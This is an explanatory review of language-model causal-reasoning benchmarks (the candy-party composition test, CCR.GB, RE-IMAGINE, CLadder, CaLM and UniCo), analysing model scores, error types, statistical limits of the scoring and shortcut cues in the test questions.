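The 10% tolerance is much stricter for the global effect than for the local ones. In 1,000 sets of candies, Celine makes a difference to Daphne in about 600, so the estimate of this local effect can be off by 60. Xinyu makes a difference to Yasmin in only about 28, so the estimate of the global effect can be off by about 3. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but a few in the same direction are enough for the model to fail. These mistakes could also come from Llama 3 misreading a reply.

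High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A model that always answers that Yasmin is happy would be right every time Xinyu was happy and about 97% of the time when Xinyu was unhappy, for an overall accuracy of 98.6%. But its estimate of the global effect would be zero, because its answers never depend on whether Xinyu is happy.

This also means that RAE tends to rise with distance even if a model does not get worse at answering. An error of 0.01 in the estimated PNS gives an RAE of about 0.02 for C→D, 0.05 for X→C and 0.36 for X→Y. A rise in RAE along the chain alone therefore does not show that a model reasons less accurately about longer chains. The share of wrong answers at each distance would be better evidence.

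Random mistakes make estimates too small on average. If a model gets a random fraction e of the answers wrong, its average estimate is (1 − 2e) times the true value. With 3% of answers wrong, each effect shrinks by 6%, which is within the tolerance. But a product of two effects shrinks by 12% and the product of all three blocks by 17%, so the products fail on average.

| Share of answers wrong | One effect | Product of two | Product of three |
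|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| 3% | −6% | −12% | −17% |
| 5% | −10% | −19% | −27% |

These are averages, and individual estimates of the global effect vary widely around them. A model that gets 3% of answers wrong makes about 60 mistakes in the 2,000 answers used for each estimate, while Xinyu matters in only 28 cases. About three-quarters of its direct estimates of the global effect would miss the true value by more than 10%.

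At an error rate of 1%, the products would usually be close enough to pass, but more than half of the direct estimates would fail. Such a model could look valid-inconsistent even though it was equally accurate on every kind of question. Some of its direct estimates would be right by chance, so if almost none were right, that would suggest systematic mistakes about Xinyu and Yasmin.

### When a perfect model could fail

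Even a model that made no mistakes could fail because of the particular candies drawn. The number of cases in which Xinyu matters averages 28 per 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the researchers compared the estimate with the exact value of 0.028, a perfect model would be within 10% only a little over a third of the time.

They could avoid this problem by calculating the true value from the same candies that the model was asked about. González and Nori did the equivalent in their divisibility test, where the true values and the model's estimates both came from the numbers 1 to 400. The task generator that Maasch and colleagues released also calculates the PNS from sampled data. But in describing their experiment, they do not specify whether the true values came from the same 1,000 sets as the model's answers.

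Using the same candies would make a perfect model's direct estimates exactly right, but its products could still be off, because the local effects come from separate samples and their product can differ from the global effect by chance. With 1,000 sets per pair, the product of the three blocks' effects would again be within 10% of the direct estimate only a little over a third of the time. Raising that to 90% would take roughly 12,000 sets per pair.

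Repeating the estimate 1,000 times does not help with this, because every repetition uses the same candies. A small inconsistency between a model's products and its direct estimate is therefore weak evidence of a reasoning error, but a very large one is hard to attribute to chance.

### The public task generator

Maasch and colleagues have released a fixed set of these problems and a tool called CCR.GB that generates new ones. Users can choose the number of guests or other variables, the number of blocks and how densely the variables within a block are connected. They can also add irrelevant details to the prompt. The rules can use "or", as at the candy party, or "and", which requires every condition to hold. Both are monotonic, so the PNS values of the blocks still multiply.

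The generator offers four themes:

- **CandyParty** requires comparing numbers.
- **FlowerGarden** uses qualities such as colours instead of numbers.
- **FluVaccine** has a medical setting.
- **ClinicalNotes** is the most complex, and loosely resembles the notes doctors write after examining a patient. A clinician helped design it.

Comparing a model's results across themes can help explain its failures. A model that does much better on FlowerGarden than on CandyParty may handle the causal structure correctly but make errors when comparing numbers. The generator creates new causal relationships each time, so a model can't rely on having seen the same problem during training.

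The questions in CCR.GB differ slightly from those in the original experiment. For each case, they cover what would happen with the cause switched on, what would happen with it switched off, and what happens without any intervention. Users can score the individual answers for accuracy or use them to estimate the PNS. Maasch and colleagues warn that testing composition requires many more cases than measuring accuracy, and that the number needed depends on the graph.

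They encourage users to test newer reasoning models on more complicated graphs, but such graphs can make the PNS very hard to estimate. With "or" rules and a 40% chance of enough candies, a party with 20 guests besides Xinyu would have a global effect of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A sample of 1,000 cases would almost certainly contain none in which Xinyu mattered. Keeping the effect at 0.028 would require lowering each guest's chance of getting enough candies to about 16%. The generator normally picks these probabilities at random, so anyone comparing small and large graphs would need to check that the true effects are similar.

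## Results on the composition test by model family

Maasch and colleagues gave the candy problem to seven language models from 2023 and 2024. Only OpenAI's o1, the one reasoning model in the group, met the standard for both external validity and internal consistency.

Five of the other six models were small ones that anyone can download: Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1 Math, a version Nvidia had trained further on mathematics. The sixth was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Four of the seven models also received the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, which adds two worked examples.

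| Model | Parameters | Without CoT | With CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | Invalid-inconsistent | Not tested |
| Llama 2 | 6.7 billion | Invalid-inconsistent | Not tested |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 billion | Invalid-inconsistent | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 billion | Invalid-inconsistent | Invalid-inconsistent |
| Llama 3.1 Math | 8.0 billion | Invalid-inconsistent | Invalid-inconsistent |
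| GPT-4o | Not public | Invalid-inconsistent | Nearly valid-inconsistent |
| o1 | Not public | Valid-consistent | Valid-consistent |

No model was invalid-consistent, the profile that a steady misreading of the rules would produce.

### Scores without worked examples

A model passes on one of the test's nine quantities (the global effect, five local effects and three products) if at least 90% of its estimates fall within 10% of the true value. Without CoT, Phi-3-Mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o never got more than 3% of their estimates that close. On the global effect, every model except o1 scored 0%, with or without CoT.

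o1 passed on all nine. If each guest has a 40% chance of getting enough candies, its mistakes can't have shifted the 28 or so cases in which Xinyu matters to Yasmin by more than about 3. o1 may also have been lucky, since even a perfect model would fail the consistency check more often than not, but a model that made many mistakes would have been less likely still to pass.

The failing models' estimates often varied widely. All estimates of an effect reuse the same replies, so some of these models must have given contradictory answers to identical prompts.

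Larger models did not consistently make smaller errors, and neither did newer versions of Llama. The two Llama 3.1 models are missing from the list of models that never exceeded 3%, which implies that each beat GPT-4o on at least one quantity. This is weak evidence about size because the downloadable models are all fairly small and three are the same size. OpenAI has also not published the size of GPT-4o, so Maasch and colleagues used GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as a stand-in.

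The average relative absolute error (RAE) on the global effect fell with each new version of Llama, but the newer versions were not necessarily better at following Xinyu's influence. If a model's answers about Yasmin never depended on Xinyu, its estimate of the effect would be zero and its RAE would be 1. A model that estimated the effect at three times its true size would have an RAE of 2, so its RAE would fall if it ignored Xinyu instead.

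### GPT-4o with worked examples

CoT made more difference to GPT-4o than to any other model. With the two examples in the prompt, on average more than 77% of its estimates of the local effects and more than 95% of its estimates of the products were within 10% of the true value. It still scored 0% on the global effect. Its overall score was 75.1%, just above the 75% that Maasch and colleagues require for a near-valid result.

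Two of GPT-4o's three products met the 90% standard. The average across all three was above 95%, so more than 85% of the third product's estimates must have been close enough.

The products were more accurate than the local effects that went into them because errors can offset each other. If one local effect is 12% too high and another is 8% too low, the first misses the 10% threshold, but their product is only 3% too high. This must have happened often, since over a fifth of the local estimates were off by more than 10%, but fewer than one in twenty of the products were. The 95% figure therefore overstates how well GPT-4o answered the underlying questions.

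GPT-4o must have combined several rules correctly for at least some pairs of guests that the prompt doesn't directly link. Three of the five local effects involve such pairs (Xinyu to Daphne, Celine to Yasmin and Daphne to Yasmin), so a model that could handle only the two directly linked pairs would average at most 40% on the local effects. GPT-4o averaged almost twice that. Maasch and colleagues compare it to a student who passes a maths quiz more from memory than from understanding. They point out that it did better on guests who are close together in the graph, and that the prompt never directly links distant guests such as Xinyu and Yasmin, but the prompt doesn't directly link those three local pairs either.

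### Mistakes in the models' replies

Maasch and colleagues read some of the replies by hand and published seven that contain mistakes. They call this analysis preliminary and do not count how often each kind of mistake occurred, so the examples do not show which kind matters most.

Llama 2 had trouble comparing numbers. In one case, Celine needed 7 candies and had 10, but Llama 2 answered that she was unhappy: "She wants at least 7 candies but got only 10." When the researchers told it to suppose that Xinyu was happy, it gave the same answer and stated that 10 was less than 7.

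The second reply contains two other mistakes. Xinyu's happiness should have been enough to make Celine happy, however many candies Celine had. Llama 2 also confused an intervention with an observation when it concluded from Xinyu's assumed happiness that she must have received at least seven candies, although she had four in the prompt.

Celine's own candies make her happy in both versions of the question, so the correct answer is yes both times and Xinyu has no effect on her happiness. Llama 2 answered no both times, which also implies no effect, so the two wrong answers did not make its estimate less accurate.

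With CoT, GPT-4o sometimes overlooked one of a guest's direct causes. In one question, it had to determine whether Yasmin would be happy if Daphne were unhappy. Yasmin is happy if Emma or Fox is happy. GPT-4o checked Emma's candies and Yasmin's own, but never mentioned Fox, who had 10 candies and would have made Yasmin happy. It repeated this mistake in several replies to the question.

In another reply, GPT-4o identified the right cause but drew the wrong conclusion. It wrote that Celine was happy and that only Celine could make Daphne happy, but concluded that Daphne was unhappy because she had just two candies. Daphne needs either enough candies or a happy Celine, not both. In the same reply, GPT-4o correctly counted Ara as happy because of his candies, even though Xinyu was unhappy, so it was not reading "or" as "and" throughout. The mistake about Daphne led it to the wrong answer for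 Emma, Fox and Yasmin. Maasch and colleagues saw the same error several times.

GPT-4o also stopped partway along a chain on the printed prompt in which Becca's candies keep Yasmin happy even though Xinyu is unhappy. It worked backwards from Yasmin to Emma and Fox, and from them to Daphne. It then stated without explanation that Celine was unhappy, and never checked Becca. Llama 3.1 made a similar mistake after fewer steps. To decide whether Daphne was happy, it looked at Celine's six candies and stopped, although Xinyu's 10 candies would have made Celine happy.

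Mistakes like these could explain why GPT-4o scored 0% on the global effect. In both of the printed replies about Xinyu's effect on Yasmin, Xinyu is unhappy and GPT-4o answered that Yasmin was unhappy too, when she was happy. If GPT-4o answered correctly when Xinyu was happy, each of these mistakes would add a case in which Xinyu appears to affect Yasmin. With Xinyu unhappy, Yasmin is still happy in about 972 of 1,000 cases. Getting 3% of those wrong would raise the number of cases in which Xinyu appears to affect Yasmin from 28 to about 57, roughly doubling the estimate.

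A few mistakes matter less for the effect of Daphne on Yasmin, because it is almost eight times as large. The two printed mistakes about this pair also push the estimate in opposite directions. Overlooking Fox makes Daphne seem to matter when she doesn't, while the wrong conclusion about Daphne hides a case in which she does matter.

### Distance between cause and effect

For every model except o1 and GPT-4o with CoT, the average RAE rose steadily with the number of guests between cause and effect. Maasch and colleagues suggest that mistakes carry over from one guest to the next and that models can lose track along a long chain. Both happen in the printed replies. Even a low error rate at each guest could add up. A model that judged each guest correctly 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would be right only 93% of the time after seven guests.

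But RAE tends to rise with distance even when accuracy does not fall, because the true effect gets smaller, so a steady rise alone doesn't show that accuracy is falling.

The size of the rise in RAE suggests that GPT-4o with CoT really was worse at the longest distance. Its average RAE was more than 10 times as high with six guests in between as with three. With a 40% chance of getting enough candies, the true effect falls from 0.130 with three guests to 0.028 with six. That alone would raise RAE by a factor of 4.6, so the absolute error must have at least doubled as well.

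That conclusion depends on the 40% chance, which is inferred from the printed prompts. With the 70% chance in the paper's formula, the true effect would shrink by a factor of 37 between three guests and six, more than enough to explain a tenfold rise in RAE. Xinyu and Yasmin are also the only pair with six guests between them, so the result could be specific to the questions about them.

### What the worked examples changed

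The CoT prompt changed several things at once, so GPT-4o's improvement is not clear evidence that writing out the steps helps a model follow causal rules.

Without examples, the instruction to be as concise as possible may have led GPT-4o to answer yes or no without working through the rules. The questions in the worked examples end with the same instruction, but their answers are several sentences long, which shows the model that a short explanation is acceptable.

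The examples also show how to handle an intervention. In one, Xinyu has enough candies to be happy, but the question includes the assumption that she is not. Because of that assumption, the answer mentions her candies but doesn't use them to determine whether she is happy. A model that had misunderstood the phrase "regardless of the candy distribution" could learn its meaning from this example.

A third possibility is that the examples made the replies easier to score. Each example ends with a clear yes or no, and GPT-4o copied the format closely, sometimes including the exclamation mark. Llama 3, which converted the replies to true or false, may therefore have misclassified fewer of them.

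Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the request to be concise and adding no examples, or by giving examples that have answers but no written steps. Maasch and colleagues compared only the original prompt and the one with worked examples, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from written steps.

The examples may also have limited the gain. Both are about Becca, so a model can solve them without following a chain. They may have taught GPT-4o to check only a guest's immediate causes, which would be consistent with its mistakes on longer chains. Adding an example about Yasmin would test this.

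The request to be concise also makes it harder to compare GPT-4o with o1. Because o1 reasons before it writes its answer, asking for a short answer does not necessarily shorten its reasoning. When the prompt contained no examples, o1 may have worked through the rules while GPT-4o answered immediately. The difference in their scores may therefore come partly from how much each model reasoned, not only from how well.

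Maasch and colleagues report that CoT produced a statistically significant change in errors for every model and quantity they compared, except o1's global effect. This is little evidence that the changes were large or useful, because treating the 1,000 overlapping estimates as independent can make even a very small change look significant. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.1 Math were still invalid-inconsistent when using CoT.

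### Counterfactual versions of maths problems

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compared more models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families on a different counterfactual test. They converted each problem in GSM8K, a public collection of school maths word problems, into a short computer program, changed the program, and used GPT-4o to describe the change in ordinary language. Running the changed program gave the correct answer to the new problem.

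In one version of the test, both the cause and the outcome are yes/no conditions. A problem about selling eggs, for example, might ask whether the seller would still earn at least $15 after using more eggs for baking. Xu and colleagues used the answers to calculate how badly each model misjudged whether the cause was necessary for the outcome and whether it was sufficient. The best possible score on each measure is zero.

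The best performer was o1-preview, an early version of o1. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models with about 8 billion parameters ranked lowest. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models did better than Phi-3-Mini and the slightly larger Phi-3-Small.

The GPT family included both the best model and some of the worst, so a model's family is a weak predictor of performance. Size seemed to matter among the Llama models. The candy experiment could not have shown this because it included only small Llama models. But Xu and colleagues used just 50 questions for this comparison, so minor differences between models could easily be due to chance.

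They also tested the models on problems with numerical answers, giving eight worked examples in each prompt. Most models solved about 95% of the original problems. Accuracy fell by around 10% for nearly all of them when only the numbers changed and the steps stayed the same. It fell further when a sentence at the end revised something stated earlier, such as how many eggs someone used. The counterfactual questions in the candy test similarly require the model to set aside what the candies imply about a guest.

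Models were less accurate on problems with a revised statement that needed three calculations than on original problems that needed seven, so the number of steps does not fully explain the extra difficulty. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the original problems may have been in the models' training data. In a fairer comparison, the revised problems were also harder than other altered problems with the same number of steps.

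Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CLadder, a set of yes/no questions about cause and effect that give the relevant probabilities. Adding a counterfactual assumption lowered accuracy by about 20%.

Their results also show that the content of worked examples can matter. Most models did much better when each example paired an original problem with an altered version than when the examples were all original or all altered. But the paired format also gave the model the original version of the test question and its answer, which may account for some of the improvement.

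### Newer models and decomposition

Searches in December 2026 found no published results for newer models on the candy problem or on CCR.GB, the public generator for such problems. The project page from Maasch and colleagues lists only the results from their 2025 paper. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but used CLadder instead.

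The candy results are therefore evidence only about models from 2023 and 2024. Since o1 had already passed with eight guests, telling stronger models apart would probably require larger graphs or more complicated rules.

No language model in the candy experiment had to perform decomposition. Maasch and colleagues defined decomposition but tested it only on simulated data, using "and" rules for the PNS and linear models for the average treatment effect. As the samples grew, the local effects they recovered by division approached their direct estimates.

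The existing yes/no answers would allow a limited test of decomposition. Researchers could divide a model's estimate for X→Y by its estimate for X→D, then compare the result with its estimate for D→Y. This would check whether the model's answers were consistent with each other, but the researchers would be doing the division. To test whether a model can work out when to divide and which effects to use, they would have to give it the other effects and ask for the missing one.

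## Calculating an average treatment effect from stated probabilities

In the candy experiment, the models answered questions about individual cases and the researchers calculated the effects. In three other tests, CLadder, CaLM and UniCo, the model itself has to work out the average treatment effect (ATE), or at least whether it is positive. Each question describes a causal graph and gives some probabilities.

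### A worked question

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, print a UniCo question about a research aircraft that can carry a dust collector. The aircraft flies in its routine setup on 97.5% of missions and in a special setup on the rest. Whatever the setup, it carries an extra sensor on 12.9% of missions. The setup and the sensor both affect whether the crew deploys the collector:

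| Setup | Extra sensor | Chance of deploying the collector |
|---|---|---|
| Special | No | 0.789 |
| Special | Yes | 0.338 |
| Routine | No | 0.111 |
| Routine | Yes | 0.576 |

The collector and the sensor then affect whether the mission brings back useful data:

| Collector | Extra sensor | Chance of useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | No | 0.716 |
| Not deployed | Yes | 0.633 |
| Deployed | No | 0.564 |
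| Deployed | Yes | 0.728 |

In the original, all of this is in ordinary paragraphs. The question is how much deploying the collector changes the chance of useful data.

The first step is to identify the causal graph from the story. Arrows run from the setup and the sensor to the collector, and from the sensor and the collector to the data.

The next step is to find what to adjust for. The sensor affects both the collector and the data, so it is a confounder. The setup affects the data only through the collector, so it can be left out.

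The adjustment formula from the hospital example then averages over all missions, with the sensor (12.9%) and without it (87.1%):

- Collector deployed: 0.564 × 0.871 + 0.728 × 0.129 = 0.5852
- Collector not deployed: 0.716 × 0.871 + 0.633 × 0.129 = 0.7053

Subtracting gives an ATE of −0.1201. Deploying the collector lowers the chance of useful data by about 12 percentage points.

Calculating the observed difference requires the share of missions with the sensor among those that deployed the collector (39.8%) and among those that did not (6.8%). These shares depend on the setup and all four deployment probabilities. The chance of useful data is 0.629 among missions that deployed the collector and 0.710 among those that did not, a difference of −0.081. The observed difference uses all ten numbers in the story, while the ATE uses five.

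Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered +0.1082. It correctly treated the question as one about an intervention, but its plan was to compare missions under current conditions with missions where the crew always deploys the collector. It should have compared always deploying the collector with never deploying it. Under current conditions the chance of useful data is 0.695, so the model's plan, carried out correctly, would have given −0.110. Its answer is close to that in size but has the opposite sign, so it probably used the wrong baseline, subtracted the wrong way round and made a small arithmetic error.

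### How the three tests pose the question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions, in 2023. A computer program generates the questions from templates, covering ten types of problem on graphs of three or four binary variables. A typical ATE question describes the graph, gives the chance of the outcome with and without the treatment, and asks whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely.

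A yes/no answer tests only the sign of the effect. In the aircraft example, the ATE and the observed difference are both negative, so a model that confused them would still get the sign right. In the hospital example, the observed difference is −0.04 and the ATE is +0.2, so the model would get the sign wrong.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced CaLM, which has three sets of ATE questions. One set has yes/no questions. The other two require a number to four decimal places, one on small graphs and the other on larger ones. Each set has 1,600 questions, in English and Chinese versions. Some graphs have realistic variables and links, some link real variables at random (for example, appearance affecting air pressure), and some use meaningless strings of letters as variable names. A model can't rely on general knowledge for the last two kinds.

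In one CaLM question, the chance of excellent fitness is 0.2598 for people who exercise little and 0.5314 for people who exercise a lot, with no confounding between exercise and fitness. The question asks for the effect of changing the amount of exercise to "little", so the answer is 0.2598 − 0.5314 = −0.2716.

Another asks how a lack of sleep before an exam affects performance in a course. Hours of study affect sleep and also affect performance through the exam score, so the model has to adjust:

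| Hours of study | Share of students | Excellent performance with too little sleep | Excellent performance with enough sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.6782 | 0.5544 | 0.9356 |
| Many | 0.3218 | 0.6374 | 0.9568 |

The effect of too little sleep is (0.5544 − 0.9356) × 0.6782 + (0.6374 − 0.9568) × 0.3218 = −0.3613. The graph would also allow adjusting for the exam score, but the question gives no probabilities for it. A model can therefore infer from the given probabilities, without examining the graph, that it should average over hours of study. This inference is much of what is supposed to be the causal part of the problem.

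UniCo makes this harder. Its graphs have 3 to 10 variables, and every variable except the starting ones has one or two direct causes. About half the questions include the full set of probabilities, whether or not the answer requires them. Dai and colleagues shuffle the variables' labels so that the numbering does not reveal the causal order, and exclude ATE questions in which the treatment has no path to the outcome. They also filter their randomly generated questions so that a model can answer fewer of them by calculating the observed difference, which equaled the ATE in 73.5% of questions before filtering and 39.2% after.

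Each ATE problem comes in one of three forms, with 400 test questions in each:

- **Symbols:** a list of arrows between variables such as X1 and X2, with tables of probabilities.
- **Code:** a short Python program that draws each variable at random from its direct causes. The program's input overwrites the treatment, which is exactly what an intervention does. The question is how often the program would return 1 with the input set to 1, compared with 0.
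- **Prose:** a story like the one about the aircraft. One language model chooses what the variables stand for, and another writes the story.

The correct answers come from exact calculation, whereas Chen, Peng and colleagues estimated CaLM's probabilities from 50,000 simulated cases per graph.

### Scores on CLadder and CaLM

CLadder's ATE questions no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Clarke and colleagues generated 1,200 new ones and gave them to models from several years:

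| Model | Correct sign of the ATE |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.6% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 99.1% |

Guessing would get about half of these questions right. The ATE questions are also unusually easy compared with the rest of CLadder. Across all ten question types, GPT-4 averaged 71.0% and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 52.1%, hardly better than chance. Many of the ATE questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows when to adjust.

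CaLM's numerical questions are harder. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, used a smaller version of the test, told each model to think step by step and averaged five runs:

| Model | Correct ATE |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% |

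An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly, so −0.36 would be wrong if the answer was −0.3613. A 14-billion-parameter model still scored 99.0% after training on similar questions, so this rule does not make them impossible. A sixth model, Qwen3-235B, scored only 0.4%. A much smaller Qwen model got more than half right, so Qwen3-235B's low score seems more likely to come from a problem with how it gave its answers than from an inability to subtract.

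Chen, Chen and Lu also built a set of questions that all require adjusting for a confounder. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 40.7% on these, compared with 57.0% on the ordinary questions. Both figures cover seven kinds of causal quantity, including the ATE. This suggests that adjustment was still difficult for a reasoning model from 2025, although these questions also involve more arithmetic.

CaLM's rules about signs may have lowered some of the other scores. o3 got only 30.0% on the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the average effect among people who actually received the treatment. Without confounding, this equals the ATE. In one example, the chance of a low-ranking job is 0.3018 for people with high incomes and 0.6564 for people with low incomes. The question asks whether high earners would have been more likely to have a low-ranking job if their income had been low. The natural answer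 is a rise of 0.3546, but CaLM subtracts in the opposite order, so the official answer is −0.3546. A model that calculated the change correctly and reported it as an increase would get no credit.

### Scores on UniCo

Dai and colleagues tested six models before giving any of them special training. The table shows their accuracy on the ATE and on four related quantities:

| Model | ATE | Joint effect | Conditional effect | Observed difference | Conditional probability |
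|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 28.7% | 17.4% | 21.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.9% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | 29.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 28.1% | 35.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0% | 55.0% | 42.0% | 39.0% | 68.0% |

A joint effect compares two ways of setting a pair of variables. A conditional effect is the effect of a treatment among cases that share some feature. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, with no intervention.

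Within each family, larger models did better, except that Qwen3-8B scored slightly below Qwen3-4B on the ATE and the conditional effect. GPT-5.4-mini was tested on only 100 questions of each type, so its 58.0% score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The form of the question also affected accuracy. Across all question types, Qwen3-8B got 35.4% right in symbols, 19.8% in prose and 16.1% in code. But the symbolic score includes five types of question about the graph alone, which have no prose or code version and on which the model scored higher. Without them, the symbolic score falls to about 28%, so its lead shrinks from about 16 points to 8 over prose, and from about 19 to 12 over code.

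Some of the difficulty in prose may come from how the questions are written. Dai and colleagues checked 50 UniCo questions by hand and found no errors, but they found problems in eight of 50 from CLadder and four of 50 from CaLM. Finding no errors in 50 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. One of the stories they print contradicts itself. It gives a 40% chance that a government will remove a bishop from a post during a quiet period, whether or not the bishop repeats some controversial remarks, and then an 80% chance if the bishop does.

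### Intervention or arithmetic?

A model can get an ATE wrong because it treats an intervention as an observation or because it makes an arithmetic mistake. The observed difference helps separate these explanations because it involves no intervention. If interventions were the main obstacle, models should do better on the observed difference than on the ATE, but all six did worse.

The aircraft example shows why. An intervention removes the arrows into the treatment, so the calculation often doesn't need the treatment's causes. To find an observed difference, the model may have to work backwards from the treatment to its causes. It also needs two conditional probabilities, and an error in either makes the answer wrong. Qwen3-8B got 42.9% of conditional probabilities right. If its errors were independent, it would get two right about 18% of the time. Its score on the observed difference was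 23.4%. The same calculation comes within five percentage points of the actual score for the other four Qwen and Olmo models, and within about seven for GPT-5.4-mini.

The results for joint and conditional effects also fit this explanation. Scores on joint effects were almost the same as on the ATE, and setting a second variable removes more arrows but doesn't necessarily add much arithmetic. Scores on conditional effects were 11 to 17 points lower. Calculating a conditional effect can require working backwards even after an intervention, as another question about the bishop shows.

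In that story, repeating the remarks affects public opinion only by changing whether the government removes the bishop. The severity of the dispute affects both the removal and public opinion. The question is what effect the remarks have among cases where the government removes the bishop. The correct answer is about −0.10, even though the remarks can't change anyone's opinion once the removal is fixed. This is because a smaller share of removals occur during a serious dispute if the bishop must repeat the remarks (77%) than if the bishop must stay quiet (90%). A model has to calculate these percentages to find the answer, and might reasonably but wrongly answer that the effect is zero.

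Other results suggest that arithmetic is only part of the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% on ATE questions where the observed difference gives the right answer and 17.8% on the rest. Some of the gap could come from treating interventions as observations, which leads to a wrong answer only in the second group. But questions in the first group can also be much simpler. If the treatment is the outcome's only direct cause, for example, the model just has to subtract one stated probability from another. Treating interventions as observations also can't explain why Qwen3-8B missed more than half of the questions in the first group.

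UniCo also tests the adjustment step separately by asking whether a set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion. Qwen3-8B got 46.9% right and Qwen3-32B got 67.0%. GPT-5.4-mini got 33.0%, even though it had the best ATE score. A score that far below half on questions with two possible answers suggests a systematic misreading or a problem with the answer format.

A model can also calculate an ATE without identifying an adjustment set. If it has all the probabilities, it can fix the treatment at 1, work forward through the graph to the outcome, and then do the same with the treatment at 0. A model that fails the back-door questions can therefore still get the ATE right.

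A more direct test would compare each wrong ATE with the observed difference for the same graph. If many matched, the models would be confusing the two. Wrong answers scattered close to the true ATE would suggest arithmetic errors, and answers like Qwen3-8B's +0.1082 would show other causal mistakes, such as using the wrong baseline.

### Scoring rules and stronger models

Dai and colleagues do not state how close a number must be to count as correct. If a model rounded 0.5852 and 0.7053 to three decimal places in the aircraft question, it would answer −0.120 instead of −0.1201. That answer would be marked wrong under an exact-match rule, even though the causal reasoning was correct. They also do not report a limit on the length of replies during testing, so some wrong answers could be calculations that were cut off before they finished.

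The Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with no extra thinking effort. The models could still write out steps in their replies, as Qwen3-8B did for the aircraft question, but they could not reason at length beforehand. The UniCo scores therefore come from fairly small models with restricted reasoning, and are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

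GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model with reasoning switched on, scored 99.1% on CLadder, but this does not show how it would do on UniCo. Olmo3.1-32B scored 97.3% on CLadder's ATE questions and 44.8% on UniCo's, while Olmo3-7B scored 88.3% and 29.6%. Getting the sign right on a small graph is evidently much easier than calculating the size of an effect on a larger one.

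## Right answers reached without causal reasoning

GPT-4's 98.5% on CLadder's ATE questions is evidence of causal reasoning only if there is no easier way to get the answers. Researchers call reaching right answers by an easier method the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was tapping its hoof until it saw the questioner relax.

Written tests can contain similar cues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on 19 tests, using little more than the words and word pairs in each question. The classifiers could not do the reasoning involved, but on nine of the tests they predicted the correct answers detectably better than chance. Language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer also tended to do better on the questions the classifiers got right,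 but those questions may simply have been easier.

### Comparing the first two numbers

Clarke and colleagues found that one can answer many of CLadder's ATE questions by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This rule gets almost every answer right, even though some questions give as many as seven probabilities.

If nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, the observed difference equals the ATE, so this rule is the correct causal calculation. A model that checked the graph and found no confounders would compare the same two numbers as a model that ignored the graph, and both would get full marks.

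The yes/no format makes this worse because it checks only the sign of an effect. Confounding often changes the size of the observed difference but not its sign, as in the aircraft example.

In CLadder, knowing the story and the version of the data is also often enough to predict the answer without looking at the numbers. The generator uses a consistent direction for each causal link in a story in the "easy" version and reverses those directions in the "hard" version.

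### What a simple classifier can and can't do

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether phrases such as "more likely" appeared. It answered 86.8% of new questions correctly across all ten types.

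According to Clarke and colleagues, Pacchiardi and colleagues found CLadder to be among the tests least open to shortcuts. That finding is compatible with the random forest's result, because a classifier that uses only words and word pairs cannot directly determine which probability came first or which was larger, while the forest was given that comparison as an input. On questions without confounding, the comparison is also the right calculation, so the forest's success on ATE questions does not come only from superficial cues.

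The forest and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on different types of question:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 65.6% | 93.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the forest overall, so its 84.4% is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

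Most of the ATE questions provide little evidence either. The forest missed about 38 of the 1,200, and only those questions can show that a model is doing something the forest can't. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning missed about 11 of the 1,200, so it answered at least about 27 of the 38 correctly, compared with about 19 expected from guessing. That is some evidence of a better method, but from very few questions.

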